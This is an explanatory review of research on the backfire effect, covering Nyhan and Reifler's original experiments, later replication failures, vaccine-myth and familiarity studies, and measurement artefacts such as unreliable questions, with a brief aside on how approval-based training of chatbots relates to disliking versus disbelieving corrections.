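# The rarity of the backfire effect and the gap between disliking and disbelieving a message

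## What the backfire effect is and how it came to be believed

The backfire effect is the supposed tendency of people to believe a false claim more strongly after someone has corrected it. The idea became famous after *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) compared two groups of conservative students. Those who read a correction saying that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003 were more likely to believe it had them than those who read no correction. Larger experiments have since mostly failed to reproduce that pattern. People's beliefs usually shift slightly towards the evidence, even when they rate the evidence and its source poorly.

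Those students read a typical correction, a message telling someone that a claim they have heard or believe is false, usually with a reason or a source. It was an extra paragraph in a mock news story, dated October 2004, about a speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The paragraph reported that Charles Duelfer, who advised the director of central intelligence on Iraqi weapons, had found that Saddam had no stockpiles of illicit weapons when American troops invaded in March 2003, and no programme to make them.

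After a supporter of the war reads that paragraph, a researcher could ask about her belief, her attitude and her rating. Her belief is how likely she thinks it is that Iraq had the weapons. Her attitude is how far she favours or opposes the invasion. Her rating is her judgement of the article, including whether it was convincing or fair and whether she trusts the people who wrote it.

She might well think it less likely that the weapons existed than she would have otherwise, but still support the war just as much and call the newspaper biased. Researchers had already seen that beliefs can change without much change in attitudes. Nyhan and Reifler cite a study in which correcting Americans about the immigrant share of the population had little effect on their attitudes towards immigration.

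### A treatment effect with the wrong sign

To say that a correction backfired is to compare two answers from one person: the answer she gives after reading it, and the answer she would have given at that moment had she never seen it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the difference between them is the treatment effect. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, define backfire (their word is "backlash") as a treatment effect whose sign runs against the message. For a correction, with belief in the false claim on a scale from 0 to 100, the sum is:

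effect = belief with the correction − belief without it

When a correction works, its effect is a negative number. Suppose the war supporter would have put the chance of Iraqi weapons at 60 without the extra paragraph. If she says 40 after reading it, the effect is −20, and she is nearer the truth even though she has not given up the claim. If she says 60, the correction had no effect. Only an answer above 60 counts as backfire. Her rating of the article is not part of the calculation, so she can call it propaganda and still say 40.

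A correction that only partly works is easily mistaken for one that backfires. Psychologists call it the continued influence effect when someone keeps reasoning from a false claim after a credible correction, and belief regression when a belief drops and then rises again. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) distinguishes both from backfire because people in these cases move in the intended direction, though not far enough or for long enough.

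A person either reads the paragraph or doesn't, so no one can observe both potential outcomes for her. Experimenters therefore randomly assign who reads it and use the difference between the two groups' average answers to estimate the average effect. They can do the same within a subgroup, such as conservatives, where most theories give reason to look for backfire.

Guess and Coppock acknowledge, though, that an experiment can show that backfire happens but not that it never does. If the average effect among conservatives clearly has the wrong sign, at least some conservatives backfired. If it has the right sign, a few may still have backfired, outweighed by people who moved the other way.

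### From boomerangs to mock news stories

The earliest report of a backfire effect that Guess and Coppock could find comes from a study of the 1940 American presidential election. Its data file, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's *Erie County Study, 1940* (1984), covers four samples of about 600 people each in one Ohio county. Interviewers returned to one sample every month from May to November. In their 1944 book on the campaign, the three researchers were explaining why a conversation might persuade better than a newspaper or a broadcast when they mentioned, in passing, "several boomerangs upon people who resented what they read or heard". These people had moved in the opposite direction from the one intended.

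That remark already links disliking a message to moving away from it. The study could not test this link because it was a survey and did not randomly assign messages to voters. A voter whose views hardened in October might have hardened anyway.

Later work made the idea more respectable. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a cult whose doomsday did not arrive, stated it forcefully in a passage quoted in Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), and a well-known 1979 experiment on the death penalty seemed to show it in the laboratory. But when Nyhan and Reifler began their experiments in 2005, few political scientists had tested whether a correction changes factual beliefs. Most existing studies measured opinions about policy and presented the facts as settled truth. Nyhan and Reifler wanted to know what happens when a correction appears where people normally see one, partway through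 a news story that also quotes the politician being corrected.

Their first experiment had 130 participants, all psychology students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest who took part for course credit. Everyone read the story about Bush's speech, attributed to the Associated Press, and some, chosen at random, also read the Duelfer paragraph. The students then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam managed to hide or destroy the weapons before the troops arrived.

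Taking all the students together, the correction made no detectable difference. The result that made the paper's name appeared when the researchers let the effect vary with political ideology, which they scored from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative). Their fitted equation comes to roughly this:

effect of the correction = 0.24 + 0.36 × ideology

By this estimate, the correction lowered a very liberal student's agreement by about 0.8 points on the five-point scale and raised a very conservative student's by about 1.3. In the raw data, among the 33 students to the right of centre, 64% of those who saw the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Among the other 97, the figures were 13% and 22%.

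Nyhan and Reifler thought that distrust of the press alone couldn't explain the conservatives' response, and the argument is a good one. A reader who distrusts a source has a reason to ignore it, which would leave her belief unchanged, but the conservatives' belief increased.

In spring 2006 they ran three more experiments with 197 respondents from the same university, attributing the stories to either the *New York Times* or FoxNews.com. The choice of outlet made no detectable difference. One story quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped to increase government revenue, and the correction said that revenue had fallen for three years running after the first cut. The correction backfired again among conservatives. Of those who saw no correction, 36% agreed that the cuts had raised revenue, compared with 67% of those who saw it. Among everyone else, the figures were 31% and 28%.

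Another story tested a false belief more likely to appeal to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only restricted federal funding for it. The correction worked on centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals, which is resistance but not backfire.

The remaining experiment went back to Iraq, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the Bush administration had been moving away from weapons as its reason for the war, that conservatives cared less about Iraq than they had the year before, and that the wording had changed. The wording deserves more attention than it usually gets. The 2005 statement included the clause about Saddam hiding or destroying his weapons, which was dropped in 2006, and the 2005 correction said that he had decided to destroy known stockpiles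 in the 1990s. A student who took in only that part of the correction could have agreed with the statement because of it.

The researchers then looked for backfire among the 34 students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem. Only eight of these students were right of centre, and the researchers concede that this "pushes the data to the limit". The estimate for the committed conservatives was in the direction of backfire but was not statistically significant, even by a loose standard. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe this as a backfire effect in a subgroup, which is more than the original figures support.

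The 2005 result also rests on less data than its percentages suggest. Sainani and Nuzzo, who host the statistics podcast *Normal Curves*, used the raw data to calculate the average answer at each of the seven levels of ideology. Most of the rise came from the ten students who called themselves simply "conservative". The five without the correction averaged 2.8, and the five with it averaged 4.2. Only four people in the study called themselves very conservative, and all four happened to be in the group without the correction. The 1.3-point rise for such students therefore comes from extending a straight line to a level of ideology where the two groups could not be compared.

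So the original evidence for the backfire effect comes from two of four experiments, and in both from conservative students at one university. Nyhan and Reifler mentioned in a footnote that a fifth experiment, on a claim in Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, produced no significant results. They also called for someone to repeat the work with people who weren't students.

### Why researchers expected people to dig in

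The result spread partly because psychologists already had an explanation for it. In worldview backfire, a correction supposedly backfires because it threatens a person's political or group identity. The main theory of why this happens is motivated reasoning, which holds that people want to be right but also want to reach particular conclusions. When the second desire is stronger, it distorts how they process evidence.

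Nyhan and Reifler describe how unwelcome information could strengthen the belief it contradicts. A conservative reads that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The news is unwelcome, so she mentally argues against it. She might recall the convoys said to have crossed into Syria, or the times the CIA has been wrong. She then has more reasons for her old view in mind than when she started, and if asked about it at that point, she gives a stronger answer than she otherwise would have.

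The last step is the doubtful one, because arguing with a correction may only cancel it. The correction backfires only if the reasons she comes up with outweigh it, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. Nyhan and Reifler didn't claim that it does, and they allowed that people who get enough clear evidence should eventually accept a conclusion they dislike.

The political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber give feeling a more direct role in their version of motivated reasoning. They argue that people make snap emotional judgements about political matters and find the reasons afterwards. In Coppock's account, a bad feeling about a message can carry over to what the message promotes. If that is right, disliking a message is a cause of backfire, and anyone who annoys an audience should expect to make it less favourable to their position.

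The legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition holds that people take in facts in whatever way keeps them in good standing with those who share their values. A voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends if she says the wrong thing about it. Guess and Coppock summarise Kahan's view that it can be "expressively rational" to hold a position at odds with the scientific consensus, because doing so reaffirms that one belongs. A correction then feels like a demand to change sides. The theory explains well why someone might not change her mind, but it needs something extra, such as the burst of counter-argument described above, to explain why she would come to believe the original claim more strongly.

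Guess and Coppock point out that all these theories allow for backfire but don't require it, so its absence would not refute them. Coppock also thinks the theorists mistook people's feelings about a message for its effect on them. Many people dislike messages that contradict them, which can make it look as though they have rejected what the messages say.

### The separate worry about repetition

Familiarity backfire is the idea that a correction can strengthen a false belief because it usually has to repeat the false claim, and repetition makes a claim feel true. It does not depend on politics or identity. Swire-Thompson and colleagues give the example of telling people that eating apricot seeds does not cure cancer. A reader may later remember the pairing of "apricot seeds" and "cancer" but forget the "not". It is well established that people tend to believe statements they have met before,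 which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, but that effect concerns repetition without a correction. For familiarity backfire to occur, repetition must increase belief by more than the correction reduces it.

The original evidence for the backfire effect was an unpublished study. Participants saw either a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine or no flyer, and answered questions half an hour later. A 2007 review, co-written by someone who had worked on the study, reported that the flyer made people's attitudes to vaccination less favourable and weakened their intention to get vaccinated. Even if that description is accurate, these changes in attitude and intention don't show that anyone came to believe the myths.

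Sainani and Nuzzo found a draft in a web archive, and its results do not match the description. People who saw the flyer rated the vaccine's importance at 3 out of 9, compared with 4 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their stated likelihood of getting vaccinated was practically the same (3.2 against 3.1). The draft may not be the final version, but it would be odd if the results had changed that much.

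The evidence was thin, but it turned into practical advice. *Misinformation and Fact checking*, Nyhan and Reifler's report with guidance for journalists, lists repeating false claims among the practices likely to make misperceptions worse. The wider public learned of the idea through entertainment. The podcast You Are Not So Smart, which made *The Backfire Effect* (2018), had covered the idea in three episodes the year before. They were the most popular it had ever made, and the web comic *The Oatmeal* turned them into a strip that spread widely on Facebook. Altmetric, which keeps a running count of where academic papers are mentioned, lists 113 news outlets for *When Corrections Fail*. Swire-Thompson and colleagues complain that journalists and bloggers often presented a finding about subgroups as if it applied to everybody and every correction.

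### Approval and AI models

The difference between disliking a correction and becoming more sure of the belief it challenges also matters for chatbots, because of how developers train them. In approval training, people rate an AI model's responses or choose the one they prefer from several. The developer usually fits a second model, called a reward model, to those judgements so that it can score new responses, and then adjusts the chatbot towards responses that score well. This process uses people's ratings, but not what the user believed afterwards or would have believed without the response. If people dislike disagreement but it does not strengthen their existing beliefs, what does a model trained on their approval learn?

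## Attempts to repeat the backfire experiments

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter were graduate students when *When Corrections Fail* came out. They later set out to map the backfire effect it described, expecting to learn which issues triggered it in liberals and which in conservatives. They posted their results as *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) and kept adding to the paper for more than a year. The final version covers five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and reports no correction that triggered backfire.

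### Fifty-two issues and one awkward question

Participants read a misleading statement by a Democratic or Republican politician. Some, chosen at random, also read a correction, and then everyone answered a question about the facts. Wood told Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, that the two of them "went to incredible lengths to find backfire". They ran experiments during the presidential primaries and picked the most controversial people and statements they could.

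Wood and Porter also corrected things that politicians had only hinted at, because they thought this would be the easiest way to provoke a politician's supporters. In 2012, for example, Representative Paul Ryan said that President Obama stood for an unqualified right to abortion. The correction said that the number of abortions had fallen steadily during Obama's first term. A reader could accept that and still believe Ryan's claim about Obama's views. But Wood and Porter separately tested corrections of literal claims, and people responded to those in the same way.

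The Mind Hacks blog post *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) quotes their results by ideology. The corrections significantly improved liberals' answers on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%. No group backfired on any issue. Three groups and 52 issues make 156 comparisons. If the corrections had had no effect, about four of these would have shown statistically significant backfire by chance.

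On about 80% of the issues, people's ideology still affected how far a correction moved them, but not in which direction. Wood said that people were "extra happy" to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side.

An earlier version of the paper contained one backfire. In November 2016, when Wood and Porter had tested 36 issues on 8,100 people, Poynter reported that they had found the effect on one issue, the belief that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Wood explained that it had appeared with "a convoluted survey item" and disappeared with a simpler one. The convoluted item was apparently the one from 2005, which included a clause about Saddam hiding or destroying the weapons. Wood and Porter reused the original story about Bush's speech in a later experiment, and in the final paper they counted no backfire on Iraq or any other issue.

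Porter suggested to Poynter that the Iraq war might have been unusually likely to produce backfire because it aroused such strong feelings for so long. The wording of the question is a better explanation, since both versions of the question were about the same war and only one produced the effect. So the most famous backfire result may well be repeatable, but only with a question that people can answer "yes" to for the wrong reason.

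Many of the participants in these experiments came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they may differ from the public in ways that affect the results. Wood and Porter partly dealt with this by using a second supplier, Lucid, whose participants are closer to the American public in political knowledge and conservatism. A harder objection to answer is that people filling in a survey for money have little reason to argue with a statistic about a half-forgotten speech. If backfire depends on people arguing back, the experiments might have missed it.

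### Fact-checking Trump during the campaign

Nyhan and Reifler answered that objection themselves, with Wood and Porter. They wanted people to have both a motive for rejecting a correction and arguments for doing so, so they ran two experiments in the last weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) describes the results.

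The first experiment concerned Donald Trump's speech at the Republican convention, in which he described crime as rising. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. On 30 September they surveyed 1,203 people through the polling company Morning Consult and 2,983 on Mechanical Turk, and randomly assigned each person one of five articles. One was about birdwatching. Another reported Trump's claims without comment. A third added a fact-check, based on FBI figures, which said the homicide rate in 2015 was half the 1991 rate.

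The last two articles gave readers a counter-argument, so Trump's supporters didn't have to think up their own reason to dismiss the correction. One included a statement by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the fact-check's figures. In the other, Manafort also said that nobody should trust the FBI, because it hadn't recommended charging Hillary Clinton over her emails.

The table shows the effects of adding the fact-check to the article about Trump's claims. Belief in rising crime and opinion of Trump are on five-point scales, and the ratings are on four-point scales.

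| Effect of adding the fact-check | Trump supporters, Morning Consult | Trump supporters, Mechanical Turk | Clinton supporters, Morning Consult | Clinton supporters, Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that crime had risen | −0.86 | −0.97 | −0.61 | −0.92 |
| Article is accurate | −0.17 | −0.21 | +0.40 | +0.65 |
| Article is fair | −0.24 | −0.30 | +0.26 | +0.56 |
| Federal crime statistics are accurate | −0.33 | −0.11 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
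| Favourable opinion of Trump | −0.10 | −0.21 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

Trump's supporters moved towards the FBI's figures at least as far as Clinton's supporters did. They also gave the article worse ratings for including those figures, and in the Morning Consult sample they had less faith in federal crime statistics after reading them. A researcher who had asked only about the article would have concluded that the fact-check had failed with the people it was meant for. (Not every drop in the ratings is solid. The fall in accuracy on Morning Consult was only marginally significant, and the fall in trust in the statistics on Mechanical Turk wasn't significant.)

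Manafort's objections weakened the correction but didn't reverse its effect. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump supporters who read either of his statements still scored more than half a point lower than those who read only Trump's claims.

The closest thing to backfire in the experiment came from Clinton supporters, who might plausibly move away from a claim because Trump had made it. In the Morning Consult sample, those who read Trump's claims without a fact-check were 0.34 points less inclined to think crime had risen than those who read about birdwatching. But this result was only marginally significant, and the difference was 0.05 points in the Mechanical Turk sample, which had more than twice as many people.

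The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate. The researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk to watch it and then reminded them of Trump's remark that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half, chosen at random, read that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. Reading this weakened the belief that unemployment had risen, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale among Trump's supporters and 0.34 among Clinton's.

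Five days later the researchers contacted the participants again. Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to say that he had won the debate if they had read the fact-check, but they liked him as much as before and were just as likely to vote for him. The crime experiment hadn't detectably changed anyone's opinion of him either, as the last row of the table shows.

*Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) also found, in both of its experiments, that people's belief in Trump's false claims stayed below its starting point after an explanation. Wood and Porter found that their corrections made no difference to people's policy preferences. Coppock (2023), summing up the evidence on fact-checked politicians, calls the effects on people's attitudes to them "minuscule at best". A supporter can accept that her candidate got a number wrong and decide that it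 isn't a reason to vote for someone else.

### Vaccine myths and the intention to vaccinate

For a while, vaccines seemed to be the exception. In 2014 Nyhan, Reifler and two co-authors showed parents a passage from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, explaining that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism. According to *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a paper on the psychology of promoting vaccination, the passage reduced belief in the myth but also reduced the intention to vaccinate among the parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines. In 2015 Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar result for the flu vaccine among people who were very worried about side effects.

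These parents did not come to believe the myth more strongly, so this isn't backfire in belief. Perhaps parents who lose one reason to avoid a vaccine look for others. A health agency would still be concerned, because it cares more about getting children vaccinated than about correcting every wrong belief.

The finding has not held up well, however. In *The limitations of the backfire effect*, Haglin (2017) repeated the 2015 experiment and found no sign of backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that she used the same methods and questions.

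Other vaccine research also seemed to show backfire in belief. In *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017), Pluviano and colleagues tested 120 people in Italy and the United Kingdom. One group read a list of common vaccine myths with a fact beneath each, a popular format for health leaflets. A week later, they believed more strongly than a control group that vaccines have serious side effects and cause autism, and were less willing to vaccinate a child. The researchers then found much the same pattern in 60 parents.

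*Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) repeated the first of these experiments with 380 people in the United Kingdom. It took its materials from the original, including a chart comparing the risks of disease with those of vaccination, and photographs of sick children, which had also seemed to backfire. The control group read about avoiding medical errors. The new study used seven questions for each outcome instead of one.

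None of the materials backfired, either immediately or a week later. The list of myths and facts reduced worry about side effects and belief in a link with autism. After a week, both were still lower than in the control group, but the differences no longer met the stricter standard the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons. None of the materials changed the intention to vaccinate. Ecker and colleagues also found no backfire when they looked separately at parents and at the third of participants most hostile to vaccines.

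The experiment had about 75 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect, as the researchers admit. But it was three times the size of the original study, which had found fairly large effects.

Ecker and colleagues also counted how many people's misconceptions strengthened or weakened between a short survey at the start and another straight after the reading. Misconceptions strengthened in 5% of those who read the myths and facts, and in 20% of those who read only about medical errors. The second group can't have been reacting against a correction, because they hadn't seen one. Without a control group, a researcher who counted people whose misconceptions strengthened would often mistake such changes for a backfire effect.

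### Whether repeating a myth does harm

A list of myths is also a good test of familiarity backfire, because it has to repeat every claim it corrects. Ecker and colleagues made the test harder by adding a group who saw the ten myths labelled as myths, but with no facts to replace them, so they got the repetition with hardly any correction. If repeating a false claim in a correction could make it more believable, this group should have believed the myths more than the control group did, but they were no more likely to believe them.

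Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants saw each false claim three times and were asked about it up to three weeks later. The delay should have favoured backfire, since people forget the details of a correction before the claim stops feeling familiar. The researchers also recruited older adults, whose memory for details is worse but whose sense of familiarity is largely unaffected. The corrections reduced belief in the false claims in every group and after every delay. Another team could not reproduce the reported result of the flu-flyer study that had started the idea of a backfire effect.

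Journalists and health agencies had meanwhile taken the advice not to repeat the myth. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) of only ten studies, which found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the false claim and those that didn't. Studies outside the meta-analysis found that a correction works better when it comes immediately after the false claim. This is probably because people need to have both in mind to notice that they conflict. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, Skeptical Science's guide to correcting misinformation, now describes repeating a myth while refuting it as safe in many circumstances.

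A correction might backfire among people who have never heard the myth, because it makes the claim familiar to them. A newspaper that denies a rumour, for example, may be the first to tell half its readers about it. In 2021 the psychologists Autry and Duarte reported evidence of such an effect. Participants who read a story that mentioned, unprompted, that a car was not blue were later more inclined to treat the car as blue than those who had read nothing about its colour. But the result came from a single story, and it was no longer significant when Autry and Duarte used a wider range of stories. Ecker and other colleagues found a familiarity backfire effect in the first experiment of *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* (2020), but not in the next two.

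Psychologists studied the question again in 2023, in three experiments with 1,156 participants. They suspected that the blue car was a special case, because denying something that nobody has suggested is odd and might make a reader wonder why the writer brought it up. They wrote news stories in which a denial would seem natural. In one, a football club left its star player out of an important match, and the chairman said that this was not because of a failed drug test. Some participants read that denial without first reading an accusation, while others read a version that didn't mention drugs.

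In the first experiment, people who had read a denial were not significantly more likely to bring up the denied cause when explaining what had happened. For the second, the researchers replaced the football story and another story with reports of a house fire and a car crash. People who had read a denial were less likely to blame the denied cause when asked straight away, but a week later the denial made no difference.

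The third experiment used denials that people had reason to doubt. The player's agent now denied the failed drug test, and a city spokesperson denied that a new sports arena had caused the city's budget deficit. When participants rated possible explanations on a scale, there was still no backfire. But when they answered in their own words, they gave the denied cause more often than people who had not seen the denial. One participant reasoned that since officials said it wasn't the arena, "it is probably due to the sports arena".

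This is the most interesting positive result among the familiarity experiments, though it probably has nothing to do with familiarity. People can reasonably take a denial from someone with an obvious motive to lie as evidence that there is something to deny. The result is also weak, because hardly anyone mentions drugs or stadiums without a prompt, so the number of written mentions starts close to zero and has almost no room to fall.

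### How far a correction moves people

In the two Trump experiments, a fact-check moved beliefs by between about a third of a point and one point on a five-point scale. Such a scale spans four points from end to end, so a correction covered between about a twelfth and a quarter of it. The researchers measured these effects within minutes, among supporters of two candidates at the height of a campaign.

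*Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) reviews the wider evidence, including two meta-analyses of corrections. These found that corrections are moderately effective on average, but less so when the subject is real-world politics. The averages may be too high because of publication bias, since studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't. But this bias may not always favor corrections, because a finding that facts make people more wrong is also very publishable.

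Even a correction that works can leave a lot of false belief behind. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump supporters who read his claims without a fact-check averaged 4.17 out of 5 on the crime question, and those who also read the fact-check averaged 3.31. Clinton supporters averaged 3.30 without the fact-check and 2.70 with it. The correction lowered both groups' averages, but it brought Trump supporters only to about where Clinton supporters stood without it, and the two groups still disagreed about crime.

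Most of the people in these experiments were American, and the evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. The British vaccine study found no backfire. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, published in 2026, reported some unwanted effects, including a greater willingness to share certain manipulative posts. These effects were mostly small and varied with the context, and the videos taught people to recognise manipulative techniques in advance rather than correcting specific claims. The experiment is a reason for caution about teaching people to be suspicious, but it provides little evidence about the effect of telling them that a particular claim is false.

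### Why false beliefs last anyway

Poll results seem more discouraging than the experiments. The press widely reported Duelfer's findings about Iraq, yet in a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42% of Americans, and 51% of Republicans, still believed that American troops had found banned weapons there. In the same year, after Barack Obama had been president for more than six years, 29% of Americans said he was a Muslim and only 39% correctly said he was a Christian. Democrats also believe myths. In 2018, 66% of them believed that Russia had tampered with the vote count in the 2016 election, although there was no evidence that it had.

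Nyhan argues that backfire doesn't explain these numbers, though many people have cited his own paper to say it does. He reasons that an experiment measures how a correction affects people who read it, while a poll mostly measures people who haven't read one, or who read it long ago and have heard the false claim many times since. A false belief can therefore last for years in a country even if every correction works on the person who reads it.

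The best evidence for this comes from records of what people read online. In the weeks before the 2016 election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy news website also visited one of the main fact-checking sites. Among people who read an article that fact-checkers had found fault with, only 3% read the fact-check. Corrections that reach so few people can't change many minds, whatever their effect on those who see them.

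Corrections also lose their effect over time, and other messages compete with them. Nyhan's example is the myth that Obama was born outside the United States. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born there, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. Politicians and commentators had kept promoting the myth to people who trusted them. In autumn 2016 Trump, who had been its most prominent supporter, disowned it, and belief in it seems to have dropped. This evidence comes from opinion polls rather than an experiment, so other events may have played a part. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cling to a myth because someone has contradicted it.

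Nyhan considers whether polls overstate false beliefs because some people give the answer they would like to be true. When researchers pay for correct answers, partisans disagree less. But on the most prominent disputes, payment reduces false answers only modestly, so he concludes that most of these beliefs are sincere. He also notes that people often get things wrong without any political motive, because they didn't think hard about a headline or had seen it before.

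More recent work on claims of election fraud supports the main part of his case. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, including Nyhan and Reifler, studied Americans around the 2020 and 2022 elections. They found that few people get a heavily skewed mix of news online, and that even Trump's supporters changed their minds about claims of fraud when the researchers randomly assigned them to read fact-checks.

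If Nyhan is right, it makes sense to spend less effort on wording corrections inoffensively and more on reducing the number of false claims. One field experiment suggests that this can work. Researchers wrote to American state legislators to remind them that fact-checkers in their state could damage their reputations, and those legislators went on to make fewer claims that fact-checkers or journalists challenged.

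## Cases where views still seem to harden

Researchers have continued to report backfire since Wood and Porter failed to find it on 52 issues. Some of these reports result from how surveys measure belief. Others probably reflect real hardening, but of attitudes or behaviour, which can change without a change in factual beliefs.

### Answers that move by themselves

Suppose a woman taking a survey rates how likely it is that testosterone treatment helps older men keep their memory, on a scale from 0 to 10. She answers 3, then 6 when she is asked again three weeks later. Her answer could have changed even if she learned nothing in between. She may have misread the question once, or she may never have had a view and picked a number each time.

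Psychologists call a question reliable when people's answers to it hold steady. They can check this by asking everyone twice and calculating the correlation between the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 means people keep their positions relative to one another, and 0 means the first answer does not help predict the second.

Unreliable answers drift in a predictable direction. Say the average answer is 6 out of 10 on both occasions, the answers are equally spread out each time, and the correlation is 0.5. The best prediction is then:

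second answer = 6 + 0.5 × (first answer − 6)

People who first answer 2 will answer 4 next time, on average, even if none of them has changed their mind. Many of them happened to answer lower than they usually would, and their next answer is likely to be closer to their usual one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Now give everyone a correction that truly lowers belief by 1 point.

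| First answer | Expected second answer without the correction | Expected second answer with it | Apparent change after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | −3 |

The correction had the same effect on people who started at 2 as on those who started at 10. But a researcher who compared only the corrected people's first and second answers would conclude that it had backfired on those who started at 2 and worked three times as well as it did on those who started at 10.

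A control group separates the effect of a correction from regression to the mean. If people who start at 2 rise to 4 after reading nothing, but only to 3 after reading the correction, the correction's true effect is −1. Nyhan and Reifler had a control group, so regression to the mean can't explain their result. But when answers are unsteady, the averages of two small groups can still differ a good deal by chance, and the Iraq result rested on 33 right-of-centre students answering a single question.

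### Twenty-one false claims, rated twice

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), measured how much of the apparent backfire comes from people answering inconsistently. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans, participants rated how far they believed 21 false claims mixed with 21 true ones, from 0 to 10. The false claims ranged from a common belief about the cause of the gender pay gap to the idea that Marmite, a British spread, is mostly meat. Straight after each rating, the correction group learned whether the claim was true and got a short explanation, while the control group got neither. Three weeks later, both groups rated all the claims again.

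The researchers counted someone as backfiring on a claim if her rating rose by at least 2 points. On the average false claim in the first experiment, 13% of the corrected group met this threshold, compared with 24% of the control group. In the second experiment, the figures were 14% and 25%. (The paper assigns these last two figures to the wrong groups, but its wording makes clear that the control group's was higher.) So about a quarter of the control group would have counted as backfiring against a correction they had never seen. The corrected group did not have a significantly higher rate on any claim.

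The backfire rate varied a lot from claim to claim, from about 3% to 34% among corrected people in the second experiment. To find out why, the researchers used the control group's two sets of ratings to calculate how reliable each question was. The less consistently people answered a question, the more of them seemed to backfire on it. The correlation between reliability and backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so reliability accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation between claims.

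If worldview backfire caused these rises, they should have been most common on claims that people thought important or firmly believed. Importance made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the claims that people believed least at the start had the highest backfire rates, which is what regression to the mean would produce.

Unfamiliar claims also had higher backfire rates, which familiarity backfire might explain. But people also gave less steady answers about unfamiliar claims, and it is hard to separate the two explanations with only 21 claims. Once the researchers controlled for how steady the answers were, unfamiliarity explained nothing further in the first experiment and only a little in the second.

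Asking several questions and averaging the answers gives a steadier measure, because some of the random errors cancel out. In their earlier review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues examined 72 measures from 31 studies. Half the measures used a single question, but 81% of the reported backfire effects came from that half. Ecker and colleagues asked several questions about each outcome partly for this reason. The remaining 19% came from measures with several questions, so unreliable single questions can't be the whole explanation.

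### Subgroups and averages

A researcher who finds no backfire overall can look for it among conservatives, then strong conservatives, then strong conservatives who follow the news, but each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. If a correction has no effect on anyone and a researcher checks 20 separate subgroups, the probability that at least one will show statistically significant backfire is about 40%. Subgroups are also smaller than the full sample, so an effect has to look larger to be statistically significant.

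Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that, as far as they know, studies have found worldview backfire only in subgroups, and the subgroups differ between studies. Nyhan and Reifler, for example, reported it among conservatives in one paper and among people very worried about vaccine side effects in another. It is usually easy to think of a reason afterwards why a particular subgroup would be touchy.

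As Guess and Coppock acknowledge, a correction may backfire for some people even when it doesn't on average. If a correction lowers belief among 100 people by an average of 20 points on a 100-point scale, all of them may have moved down by 20, or 80 may have moved down by 30 while the other 20 moved up by 20. Identifying the people whose ratings rose doesn't show which happened, because many ratings also rise in a control group.

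The more promising approach is to predict what kind of message or situation would harden people's views, randomly assign people to it, and then repeat the experiment with new people. Defenders of motivated reasoning have long predicted that people harden their views when someone challenges one they care deeply about, especially if the challenge makes them angry.

### Insults and people's most important views

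An issue can get heavy news coverage and still not matter much to a particular reader, so experiments on controversial topics may never have tested views that mattered to their participants. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2025) asked each participant to write down a political position they cared deeply about. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote arguments about that position (the later experiments used an improved version of the model). Participants named 66 different issues. When those in one experiment were asked how long they had held their position, about three quarters said more than four years.

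The first two experiments used short, fairly neutral arguments. Participants read arguments for their position, arguments against it or a mixture, and wrote down their thoughts about each argument. In the first experiment, 9% of the responses to favourable arguments were dismissive, compared with 25% of the responses to unfavourable ones. According to the theory of motivated reasoning, arguing back like this makes people more convinced. But the strength of participants' positions barely changed, and their certainty stayed the same or fell slightly. In the third experiment, reading a passionate but civil paragraph against their position lowered participants' agreement with it by half a point on a seven-point scale.

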